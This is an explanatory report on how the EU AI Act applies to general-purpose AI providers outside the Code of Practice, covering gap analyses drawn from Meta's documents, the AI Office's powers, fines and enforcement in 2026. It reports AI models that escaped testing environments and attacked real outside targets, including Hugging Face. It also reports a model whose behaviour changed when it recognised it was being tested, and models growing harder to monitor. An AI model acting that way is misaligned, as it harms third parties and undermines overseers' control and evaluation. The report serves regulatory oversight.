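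By December, the list of missing summaries had grown to 46 models, all from signatories, including 14 from Google and six from Anthropic. This is weak evidence that signatories comply less than other companies, because signatories release many models and the list is clearly incomplete, with nothing from Moonshot AI or Alibaba. Some entries are also debatable. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the AI Accountability Lab accepts that Sol might not need its own if OpenAI built it from Luna.

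Meta's summary for Muse Spark scored 53.61 per cent for transparency and 48.64 per cent for usefulness in AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026). Its worst weakness is that, where the template asks for crawler names, domains and opt-out measures, it links to a developer page that Meta may update "from time to time". A rights holder who reads that page today cannot tell what Meta's crawlers did when they collected the data. Meta put the model on the EU market on 8 April 2026, but the summary is a second version from July. The Lab could not find the first, so outsiders cannot check whether Meta published one on time.

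xAI did better on timing. It dated its summary for Grok 4.5 six days before the model reached the EU market, and its update for Grok 4.6 on the day of release. The AI Accountability Lab criticised it for not mentioning the removal of child sexual abuse material, which the template singles out as a type of illegal content to address. The August update did not fix this, as SpacexAI still refers only to filters, keyword rules and classifiers for content that may be illegal.

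In August the researchers found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. By December they had also graded summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, so the claim that Chinese companies do not publish them is out of date. They still had none from Moonshot AI or Alibaba. That does not prove a breach, because the duty depends on whether a company has placed its model on the EU market, as Maynard notes about Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

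## Reporting to the AI Office and writing the gap analysis

The AI Office sees little of a provider's evidence unless the provider sends it. Signatories send their Frameworks and Model Reports without being asked. In Section 5.1 of the Guidelines, the European Commission asks for something comparable from non-signatories, who "will have to report the measures they have implemented to the AI Office". It also expects them to explain how those measures ensure compliance, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code.

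### Which parts are law

The Guidelines are not binding, so the phrase "will have to" cannot create the legal duty it suggests. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Guidelines with an earlier working paper, points out that the Commission gave no legal basis for expecting this information, except when the Commission requests it.

The strongest basis for a duty to report unprompted is the wording of Articles 53(4) and 55(2). A provider outside the Code must "demonstrate" its alternative means "for assessment by the Commission", and the Commission cannot assess measures it has never seen. A provider could reply that the legislature explicitly required unprompted filings for systemic-risk notices and serious incidents, and would have done the same here if it had wanted a filing. That argument would probably defeat a fine imposed only for the missing report. But the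 provider must still demonstrate compliance, and if it starts writing its explanation after a formal request arrives, it will be working against a deadline.

| Step | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model that meets the systemic-risk threshold | Article 52(1) | Law |
| Report serious incidents | Article 55(1)(c) | Law |
| Supply technical documentation on request | Article 53(1)(a) | Law |
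| Demonstrate alternative adequate means | Articles 53(4) and 55(2) | Law, with no set form or deadline |
| Report the measures without waiting for a request | Guidelines, Section 5.1 | Expectation |
| Explain how the measures ensure compliance | Guidelines, Section 5.1 | Expectation, though hard to separate from the duty to demonstrate |
| Compare the measures with the Code | Guidelines, Section 5.1 | Suggestion |
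| File through EU SEND | The Commission's filing instructions | Worded as mandatory, but not in the Act |

### Filing the report

EU SEND is the platform through which providers submit documents to the AI Office. The European Commission lists five kinds of filing:

- notices that a model meets the systemic-risk criteria
- requests to reassess a model's designation
- serious incident reports
- signatories' Frameworks and Model Reports
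- reports from non-signatories under Section 5.1

Meta does not need the fourth kind. xAI may need both the fourth and the fifth because it signed only one chapter of the Code, although the instructions do not mention partial signatories. If a provider has an authorised representative, the representative can file on its behalf.

The Commission describes the fifth filing in two slightly different ways. On the EU SEND page, it is a report on how a non-signatory "intend[s] to comply", while the Guidelines refer to measures the provider has already implemented. A plan might satisfy the first description, but it would be weak evidence for a model already on the market. Neither text sets a deadline. A sensible order of work would be:

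1. During training, notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold. The AI Office also encourages informal contact at this stage.
2. Before release, complete the gap analysis for the exact version going on the market.
3. By the day of release, file the report with the gap analysis and the main evidence.
4. After release, report serious incidents and send an update whenever the model or its safeguards change.

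The date in the third step is a recommendation, made because the duties apply from release. Paperwork can easily lag behind a release, as it may have with Meta's first Muse model. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and discussed its safety report the same day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The public copy of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, but it may be a later version of a report that already existed at release. Even if it isn't, a signatory that had sent the AI Office an interim report in good faith would still have been within the 15 business days the Code allows.

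A provider can include material in the filed report that it would redact in a public version, such as test logs or security reviews, because the Commission has committed to protecting trade secrets and information that bears on public security. Linking to a public safety report takes less effort but gives the AI Office only public information.

### The form of the gap analysis

The Commission has not prescribed a layout. Six columns are enough:

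- The duty: the exact provision of the Act, such as Article 55(1)(c).
- The Code measure: its number and a short paraphrase.
- The provider's measure: what the company does, who does it and since when.
- The difference: one of three findings, with the details.
- Why the provider still meets the duty: the argument, addressed to the Act's wording.
- The evidence: a document, log or test result, with its date and the model version.

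Each row of the gap analysis records one of three findings: "same", "different but equivalent" or "absent". A row marked "same" needs evidence that the provider does what the Code sets out, but no argument. A row marked "different but equivalent" needs the most explanation, because the provider has to show what its own method achieves. Equivalence should be judged against the duty in the Act, which is the better standard of adequacy, with the Code measure as a comparison.

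If a provider has not adopted a measure in the Code, it needs to check whether the Act requires that measure. Article 55 does not require a provider to publish a summary of its risk framework, so a provider that doesn't publish one can cite this in the gap analysis without further explanation. But a provider with no procedure for reporting incidents is in breach of the Act, and its entry needs to set out a plan to fix this, with a date.

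Such a plan was easier to file in the first year, when the Commission could not yet impose fines. In the Guidelines, the Commission invited providers that foresaw difficulties with models they were training or planning in August 2025 to say how and when they would comply. Now that it can impose fines, a candid entry might help it prove an infringement. In EU competition cases, the Commission may not compel a company to admit wrongdoing, but that protection would not help much if the company volunteered the admission. The provider should therefore close the gap before filing if it can. Leaving out the row is a poor alternative, because the AI Office knows the Code's measures and would notice.

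One row per measure is sometimes too coarse. Measure 8.1 of the Code, for example, divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission included a detailed checklist for this measure in its October 2026 report, and a non-signatory could give each item its own row.

Meta's current safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, shows why this helps. Meta's board oversees regulatory compliance, and an internal governance team reviews risk management. The Chief AI Officer oversees all evaluation and mitigation and also approves releases, and a Director of Alignment and Risk works under that officer. A single row marked "responsibilities assigned" would be accurate, but the AI Office could not tell from it whether the person who monitors risk can resist pressure to release.

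### What existing comparisons can supply

Stelling and colleagues have already done some of this matching. They reviewed safety frameworks, model cards and similar public documents from more than a dozen companies, including Meta, and collected the passages relevant to each measure in the third draft's 16 safety and security commitments. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures.

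A provider can copy this method for the columns on the Code and on its own measures. It can also cite the passages to argue that a practice is common in the industry, though cautiously, since five companies out of more than a dozen may be a minority.

The study is much less useful for the columns on equivalence and evidence. Stelling and colleagues did not assess legal compliance, and a passage in a policy document does not show that the company followed it. Their report came out on 11 July 2025, the day after the final Code, but it uses measures from a draft. The draft had sixteen safety and security commitments and the final Code has ten, so anyone using the comparison has to match each draft measure to the final text first. The Meta passages are also out of date, because they predate the 2026 framework and all the Muse models.

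### A worked example from Meta's documents

The table below is a reconstruction from public documents, and Meta may have filed something quite different. Meta does not appear to have said publicly whether it has filed a report under Section 5.1, and Constantin does not mention one when writing in October about Meta's position under the AI Act. This is little evidence that Meta has not filed, because filings through EU SEND are confidential.

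The example uses Muse Spark 1.1 and assumes that the model carries systemic risk. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) describes the model. The applicable framework is the version dated 7 April 2026, which replaced the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025.

| Duty | Code measure | Meta's measure | Difference | Why Meta may still meet the duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
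| Assess systemic risks, Article 55(1)(b) | Assess four specified risks | Thresholds for chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks | Partly the same; harmful manipulation absent | Meta handles slower harms through other processes, which it would have to describe | July report for the three risks; separate evidence for manipulation |
| Mitigate systemic risks, Article 55(1)(b) | Risk tiers and acceptance criteria with safety margins | Release only if safeguards reduce risk to "moderate or lower" | Different but arguably equivalent | Meta's tests aim to find the upper limit of what the model can do | Risk ratings before and after safeguards |
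| Evaluate the model, Article 55(1)(a) | Outside evaluators by default | Outside experts "where appropriate" | Different but arguably equivalent | Outside testers did examine Muse Spark | Their results, with dates, access and model version |
| Report serious incidents, Article 55(1)(c) | First report within 2 to 15 days | Report critical incidents "as appropriate" | Deadlines absent | Meta may have an internal procedure that is fast enough | The procedure and an incident log |
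| Protect the model, Article 55(1)(d) | Security Goal and measures to meet it | Baseline controls, with tighter access for riskier models | Different, equivalence unproven | The controls may stop the relevant attackers | Attack exercises and access reviews |

Meta's choice of risks is the biggest problem in the table. Meta sets thresholds only for harms that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. A campaign that slowly distorts public opinion would usually be neither immediate nor irreversible. Meta assigns gradual harms to "other safety and integrity processes" outside the framework. Those processes might satisfy Article 55, but Meta would have to describe them and show that they covered this model. Its social engineering tests are not a substitute, because deceiving one target is different from manipulating a population.

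Meta also leaves radiological and nuclear risks for further study. It argues that the difficulty of getting materials, more than a lack of expert knowledge, prevents nuclear attacks. This argument is reasonable for nuclear weapons but less persuasive for radiological ones, since hospitals and industry use radioactive sources. A separate line for each would show the difference.

The scopes also differ. Meta's framework applies to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and to models trained with less compute that Meta judges capable enough in the framework's risk areas. The EU presumes systemic risk starting at 10^25 operations. A model between the two thresholds could therefore count as having systemic risk under EU rules without falling under the framework, and Meta would need other evidence for that model.

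Meta's release thresholds are closer to the Code. Meta rates a model before applying safeguards, and rates it high if deployment could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards reached the high rating for chemical and biological risks, and Meta could not rule out a high rating for cyber risks. Meta released the model after concluding that its safeguards had reduced all of these risks to "moderate or lower".

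Some of the triggers are cautious. In the cyber tests, Meta moves on to harder challenges once a model succeeds within ten attempts in at least 75 per cent of cases in any category of simple hacking exercise. A model with only a 13 per cent chance of solving an exercise on each independent attempt would reach that level, because 1 − 0.87^10 is about 75 per cent.

Other criteria are looser. Meta's example of an acceptance criterion for loss of control is a score of at most 50 per cent on a test of agentic misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by a model acting on its own. The criterion applies only to models with certain capabilities. Meta reports that the first Muse Spark scored 47.7 per cent, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. "Criterion met" would be a poor entry for the first Muse Spark because it would hide how close the score was to the limit. Muse Spark 1.1 has a much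 better case, with a score of 1.1 per cent.

This row would be wrong if it relied on the 2025 framework, which required Meta to stop development at the critical threshold and not to release at the high one. The current version allows Meta to continue at both thresholds if safeguards reduce the risk enough. But a model previously reached the thresholds only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and the new standard is easier to meet. The gap analysis should describe the change as looser in one respect and stricter in the other.

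Meta's record on external evaluation is better than its policy. Its framework lets Meta decide whether to use outside testers. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, nevertheless tested the first Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. Meta followed up and found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. Apollo's finding was unwelcome for Meta, which is good evidence that Apollo was independent.

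*Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a second outside evaluation, by Irregular, a firm that specialises in offensive security. Irregular used multi-stage attack scenarios and smaller tasks in areas such as network security. Both outside evaluations were of the original model. For version 1.1, Meta reports outside red-teaming, in which testers attack the model's safeguards, but it should also state whether anyone independent repeated the tests for dangerous capabilities. The Commission has said it will take into account that outside evaluators are still developing their methods. That might excuse some inconsistency between testers, but it would not excuse Meta for giving no explanation.

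The incident row is the easiest to complete but currently has the least in it. Meta promises in its framework to identify incidents and report critical ones "as appropriate", but sets no time limits. Meta would not have to adopt the Code's limits, but "as appropriate" does not show that it will report without undue delay.

This row must also reflect the European Commission's broad view of serious incidents. Its Guidelines apply the Act's definition, which was written for AI systems, to malfunctions of the model itself. They also count serious cybersecurity breaches, which the definition does not list, including cases where model weights leave the company or the model copies its own weights elsewhere. A non-signatory can still dispute this interpretation in court, but it should not design its procedure on the assumption that it will win.

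Meta has a real incident to put in the row. The US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 7 August about an incident Meta had disclosed two days earlier. During cyber evaluations, Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet, then attacked and compromised a real target on its own. It is debatable whether the Commission's wording on cybersecurity breaches covers a model's attack on somebody else, though harm to the victim might bring the case within the Act's definition anyway. The AI Office would want to know when Meta's staff noticed the attack, when they understood that the model was responsible and when they told the regulator. If Meta decided it had no duty to report, the row should include its reasoning.

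The incident also affects the row on risks. Meta's loss-of-control thresholds cover failures to evaluate a model before release and to monitor it in operation, but Meta lists losing the ability to contain a model as a subject for more research. A month before the disclosure, it had rated Muse Spark 1.1 "moderate or lower" for loss of control. The incident doesn't prove that rating wrong, because the cause may have been a badly isolated test rather than a model resisting control. But after the incident, a gap analysis that omits containment is hard to justify.

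Meta promises baseline security controls for model weights and tighter access as a model becomes more dangerous. At the critical level, but not at the high level, it qualifies this promise with "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". It is odd to allow for commercial convenience only when the danger is greatest. Article 55 requires adequate protection and contains no such exception, so Meta would have to show that the qualification makes no practical difference. The framework sets no Security Goal and refers to internal and external threat actors only in general terms, so the AI Office could not tell whether Meta's defences are meant to stop a criminal gang or only a careless employee.

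### Where a gap analysis is likely to fail

Non-signatories do not appear to have published any gap analyses, so the usual mistakes are easier to predict than to document. Meta's public reports serve a different purpose, but they contain useful examples of most of these mistakes.

The most obvious risk is presenting policies without evidence. The July report devotes many pages of results to cyber capabilities, but its section on security practices is one short paragraph that describes a "multi-pronged, lifecycle-driven framework" and refers to the pillars set out in Meta's April report. The July report shows how often the model solved a hacking exercise, but not whether anyone tried to steal version 1.1's weights as a security exercise, or what the result was. A confidential filing could include this information.

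Evidence can also be sound but come from an earlier version of the model. In April, Meta rated the first Muse Spark "moderate or lower" for cyber risks because of its limited capabilities and its refusals. The model solved 65.4 per cent of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, at the first attempt. Version 1.1 solved 92.9 per cent, and ten weeks after the April report Meta could no longer rule out a high cyber risk rating before safeguards. The score on a test of situational awareness, which bears on whether a model can recognise an evaluation, rose from 29.3 to 55.1. A gap analysis for version 1.1 that cited the April results would have been wrong about cyber risk, which had changed the most.

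Even scores for the same model may not be comparable. StrongREJECT v2 measures how often attackers get past a model's safeguards. Meta reported a rate of 44.6 per cent for the first Muse Spark in April and 25.2 per cent in July. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell, from 81.7 to 51.0 per cent, which suggests that the test had changed and not the models. The evidence column therefore needs to include the test's settings as well as its name.

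Meta has sometimes avoided the version problem by writing separate reports. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several agents work together on an answer, and concludes that the mode stays within the same risk thresholds as Muse Spark. Meta would need to take the same care with the series it launched on 12 October. *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as Meta's most capable so far. Results for Muse Spark could help explain Meta's methods but could not show that either new model is safe.

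Smaller changes are easier to overlook. Meta presumes that a model keeps its risk rating after "non-material" fine-tuning or the addition of tools, even when the change increases relevant capabilities. It writes a new report only if the change meets certain criteria, such as a substantial increase in computation. This rule is workable for publishing reports but less suitable for reporting to the AI Office, which expects detailed information about modifications throughout a model's life.

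The Guidelines make the problem more pressing because, as Orrick explains, they treat anything the original provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computation it takes. A provider therefore cannot treat an update as a new product and leave the old file unchanged. For most updates, a change log would be enough, listing the date, what changed, which tests the provider repeated and whether any row of the gap analysis is now wrong. If the provider considers a change immaterial, it should explain why in a sentence.

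Unexplained claims of equivalence are harder to spot because the row looks complete. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office has to enforce the Act against definitions that companies write themselves and that are hard to compare. For example, "moderate or lower" is Meta's own label, and nothing in the Act or the Code says that a model with that label carries an acceptable risk. To argue that the risk is acceptable, Meta would have to say which attacks the remaining risk includes, why it chose its pass marks and what result would have stopped the release.

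In the row on external evaluation, Meta should name the evaluator and the model version, give the number of days and the level of access the evaluator had, and report what the evaluator found and what Meta changed as a result. If Meta wrote only that it consults outside experts where appropriate, and that this is equivalent to the Code, the AI Office would have nothing to check. If Meta decided against an outside test for one of the risks, it should explain who made that decision and how its own staff assessed that risk instead.

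## How the AI Office checks a provider outside the Code

Once a non-signatory has reported how it complies, the AI Office can accept the report, ask questions about it or run its own tests on the model. In its Guidelines, the European Commission warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access throughout a model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes to the model. Bristows' *General Purpose AI Code of Practice compliance tools published* (2025) interprets this as a message that refusing to sign "may be more trouble than it's worth".

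The warning is a prediction about how the Commission will use its discretion. It has no counterpart in the Act, where Articles 91 to 93 set the same conditions for OpenAI as for Meta. The reason behind the warning also suggests that a provider should face fewer questions if it tells the AI Office more.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", informal discussions that it has held with providers since 2025. It may use its formal powers if these are not enough. Nothing limits the dialogues to signatories, so a non-signatory such as Meta could also take part.

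### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask for the documentation a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach. The scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its work.

Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Act sets no minimum period for replying. A provider can ask for an extension before the deadline expires, but it must give reasons, and the Commission will consider whether the delay would harm its investigation.

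It is less clear what happens to a provider that does not answer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the Commission would send a second request, and the company would risk a fine only if it ignored that one too. This resembles EU competition law, where a company can be fined for a misleading answer to a "simple request" but not for silence, unless the Commission has issued a formal decision ordering it to reply. The AI Office titled its first requests under the AI Act "Simple request for information". But Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request, so waiting for a second one would be risky.

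Accuracy matters more in a formal reply than in the report a non-signatory files unprompted. Article 101 mentions incorrect, incomplete or misleading information alongside Article 91 requests, which suggests that its fine for such information does not cover voluntary filings. A careless error in a gap analysis might therefore escape that fine, but not if the provider copied it into a formal reply. The provider remains responsible for a reply even if its lawyers write it. The law firm WSGR advises companies to decide in advance who will take charge of a request, who will review the reply and who will check its accuracy.

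A non-signatory has more to check because it describes its measures in its own terms. Suppose it refers to outside testing of "our models" in its gap analysis, but its later reply shows that the testers saw only an older version. The AI Office would want an explanation even if nobody meant to mislead it.

### Evaluations and access to the model

The AI Office can also test a model itself, after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds:

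- The information from Article 91 requests is not enough to assess whether the provider complies.
- The AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after the scientific panel has raised a formal alert. This ground applies only to models with systemic risk.

On the first ground, a vague reply can lead directly to an evaluation. If the AI Office asks how well a model resists attempts to remove its safeguards, and the provider answers only that the safeguards are "robust", the AI Office still lacks the information it asked for. Test results and a description of the test method might settle the question. On the second ground, even a complete reply does not prevent an evaluation, because the AI Office can act on the risk without first finding the provider's information inadequate.

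The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets detailed rules for evaluations. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission requests access, its decision must specify the access it needs, the technical means and the deadline. Access can extend far beyond the customer interface to the source code, the weights, the hosting infrastructure and the ability to change the system's state during a test. It can be as extensive as the access the provider's own employees have.

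The provider must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. If evaluators needed 100,000 runs and the provider allowed 1,000 a day, for example, the work would take more than three months. The Commission can prevent this by setting a minimum throughput. It can also require the provider to stop logging what the evaluators do. Otherwise the provider could learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

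The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and any contracts they have had with it over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel without an open call. Its page on the panel lists 60 members, including Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tested the first Muse Spark. If Apollo had worked under contract for Meta in the relevant period, the Commission would have to consider that before appointing him to evaluate a Muse model.

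A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end an appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. Experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols. A company handing over the weights of an unreleased model should raise any concerns about those protocols before access begins.

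The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 by early December 2026. The best-known disputes over access came before its powers began and involved two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. Signing the Code had not settled in advance how much of their models the Commission could see. OpenAI gave it access to a new model voluntarily, while Anthropic faced pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos. IAPP quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that from August the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed".

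### Required measures and withdrawal

If the Commission wants a provider to change something, it can use the powers in the European Commission's *Article 93*. It may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives
- measures to reduce risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level
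- restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it

Although the Act calls these requests, ignoring one can lead to a fine.

Article 55 is missing from the list of obligations in Article 93. If the AI Office decided that xAI's training summary was inadequate, the Commission could request a better one under Article 93. If the AI Office decided that Meta's procedure for reporting incidents was too slow, the Commission would have no equally direct power. It could evaluate the model, but might find nothing wrong with the model itself. It could also fine Meta for breaching Article 55, or persuade it to change the procedure. The wording allows the Commission to have the model withdrawn, but that would be hard to justify as a proportionate response to slow reporting. The legislature may not have intended this gap, which affects signatories as much as companies outside the Code.

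Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue. During the dialogue, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding while declaring that it has no further grounds for action. Meta could settle a dispute over one model this way without adopting the whole Code. If it then broke its commitments, the Commission could reopen fining proceedings.

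Article 94 adds procedural rights taken from the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must give the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. Except in urgent cases, the provider has at least ten working days to respond before the measure is taken.

The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens fining proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding of an infringement. It can use these measures to keep a model off the market, which may be a greater threat than a fine to a company about to launch in the EU.

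A provider would have a reasonable legal argument against such an order. Articles 92 and 101 authorise the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fining decisions. Neither article mentions interim measures, and an implementing act is not supposed to add important new powers to the law it implements. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the implementing regulation only explains how the Commission will act in an emergency. The EU courts would have to decide. There is no public sign that the Commission has ordered interim measures or used Article 93.

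### The maximum fine for Meta

Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can impose a fine if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently breached the Act, failed to answer a request for information or answered it wrongly, did not carry out a requested measure, or refused access to a model.

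Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025. For a decision taken in 2026, the maximum would therefore be:

3% × $201 billion ≈ $6.0 billion

That is about $1 billion more than the maximum based on Meta's 2024 revenue. A decision in 2027 would use Meta's 2026 revenue, and every additional $10 billion of revenue raises the maximum by $300 million.

This assumes that the Commission counts the whole group's turnover. Meta could argue that only its Irish subsidiary's turnover counts, because its training summary for Muse Spark names that subsidiary as the provider and Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers". The Commission would probably resist, since a company could otherwise reduce its maximum fine by choosing which subsidiary to name. In competition cases, the Commission uses group turnover.

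For a small developer, the €15 million limit matters more. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that the maximum fine stays at €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30 per cent of its turnover. The Commission must consider proportionality, so a fine of that size is unlikely for a minor breach, but a small company outside the Code risks a larger share of its turnover than Meta does.

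The amount of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Commitments made in a code of practice also count, but the Commission says in the Guidelines only that commitments a company has *implemented* may be a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. A signatory that promised outside evaluation and then skipped it would probably get little credit. Its promise might also help to show negligence, because the company knew what to do.

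Non-signatories can also get some of this benefit, because Article 101 treats binding commitments made under Article 93 in the same way as commitments in a code. Meta could earn some credit by offering specific measures in a structured dialogue, although it would have to be in a dispute with the Commission first. Good evidence that it met its duties by other means would help it more, because without an infringement there would be no fine to reduce.

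### How a fining case would proceed

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond. Under the July regulation, the provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages of at least 12-point type. It can attach annexes beyond the page limit only if they are purely evidential.

Fifty pages gives a provider little room to defend its own way of meeting all four duties in Article 55. A gap analysis written for the response would probably count towards the limit, because it is mostly argument. If the provider had already filed one with the AI Office, the response could refer to it.

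The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Complete versions of almost everything else go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not show them to the company. Suppose the Commission relied on a rival's confidential test results to argue that Meta's evaluations fell short of the state of the art. Meta's outside experts could see the full results, but its own engineers, who know its models best, could see only a redacted version. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold documents even from the outside advisers.

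Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for a fining case agrees that the Commission may disclose them under these rules. If Meta supplied material for a case against another developer, it would need to identify its business secrets and be ready to justify each claim. The Commission may treat unmarked information as not confidential.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct is continuing, from the day it ends. The period restarts each time the Commission requests information or model access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. The overall limit is ten years, extended by however long a decision is before the EU's Court of Justice.

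For example, suppose a provider has no working incident procedure until 1 October 2026. The Commission would have until 1 October 2031 to fine it. If the Commission sent a relevant request for information on 1 March 2028, the deadline would move to 1 March 2033. Further requests could extend the deadline, but not beyond 1 October 2036 unless there were a court case. A provider should therefore keep its evidence for at least ten years, even where the Act lets it discard documents sooner.

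These rules are final. They are easy to confuse with a separate draft on a similar subject, published in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the draft covers AI systems under the Commission's direct supervision, under Articles 75c and 75d of the Act. These are systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The draft also has a five-year limitation period, with a ten-year cap, and likewise restricts much of the file to outside advisers. Consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the draft by the end of the year.

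Meta will probably be subject to both sets of rules. If the Commission examined Muse Spark as a model, the July regulation would apply. If it examined the Muse agent, or an assistant inside Instagram, the October rules could apply once adopted. The 2026 amendments also gave the Commission inspection powers over these systems, which Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for models. The Commission could therefore obtain information about a Meta model by investigating a product that uses it.

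### The record since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* is by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He had found the AI Office very cooperative before August, and he reads the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to have their documents ready.

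| When | Who received questions | What the Commission asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 24 August | Some developers of the most advanced models | Security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release |
| Week of 24 August | More than 30 AI companies | Compliance with EU copyright rules |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic | AI agents that had attacked outside organisations |
| Reported in November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Further details of incidents and changes to safety practices |

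Reports of the August requests differ slightly. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, describes requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and training. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received copyright questions, but only some developers of the most advanced models received safety questions. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which supports Euractiv's account.

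The safety questions covered matters on which a non-signatory would need its own evidence anyway. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or AI itself, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. Not every provider received these questions because, Virkkunen said, the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months.

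The Commission chose recipients of the copyright questions differently, writing to developers that had not published their training summaries or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Signatories were responsible for many of the summaries known to be missing, so signing the Code offered little protection from these questions. A company outside the Code that had published its summary and answered the informal questions should not have been an obvious target.

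The Commission's October requests for information (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*) followed two incidents during the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026, citing Euronews). Evidently, a provider that volunteers information can still receive a formal request for more.

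According to a report summarised in Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, the Commission asked the two companies for additional information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The summary doesn't date the request, so this may be a more detailed account of the October questions rather than a further round.

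Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the companies as under investigation, which was fair in the everyday sense but did not mean that fining proceedings had begun.

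Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them because it exempts research activities. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The dispute also matters to Meta, because Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real target during Meta's own evaluations. Any interpretation the Commission adopts for OpenAI and Anthropic should also apply to Meta, since signing the Code does not change the Act's scope.

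### Whether non-signatories face closer scrutiny

A proper test of the Commission's warning requires knowing how many requests each company received and how detailed they were. The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission.

In August, the Commission's list had 21 full signatories. Even if the Commission had sent copyright questions to all 21, at least ten of the "more than 30" recipients had not signed the whole Code, so non-signatories received a substantial share of the requests. This doesn't show that they were more likely than signatories to receive one, because nobody knows how many companies outside the Code have placed a general-purpose model on the EU market. There may be many more of them than signatories.

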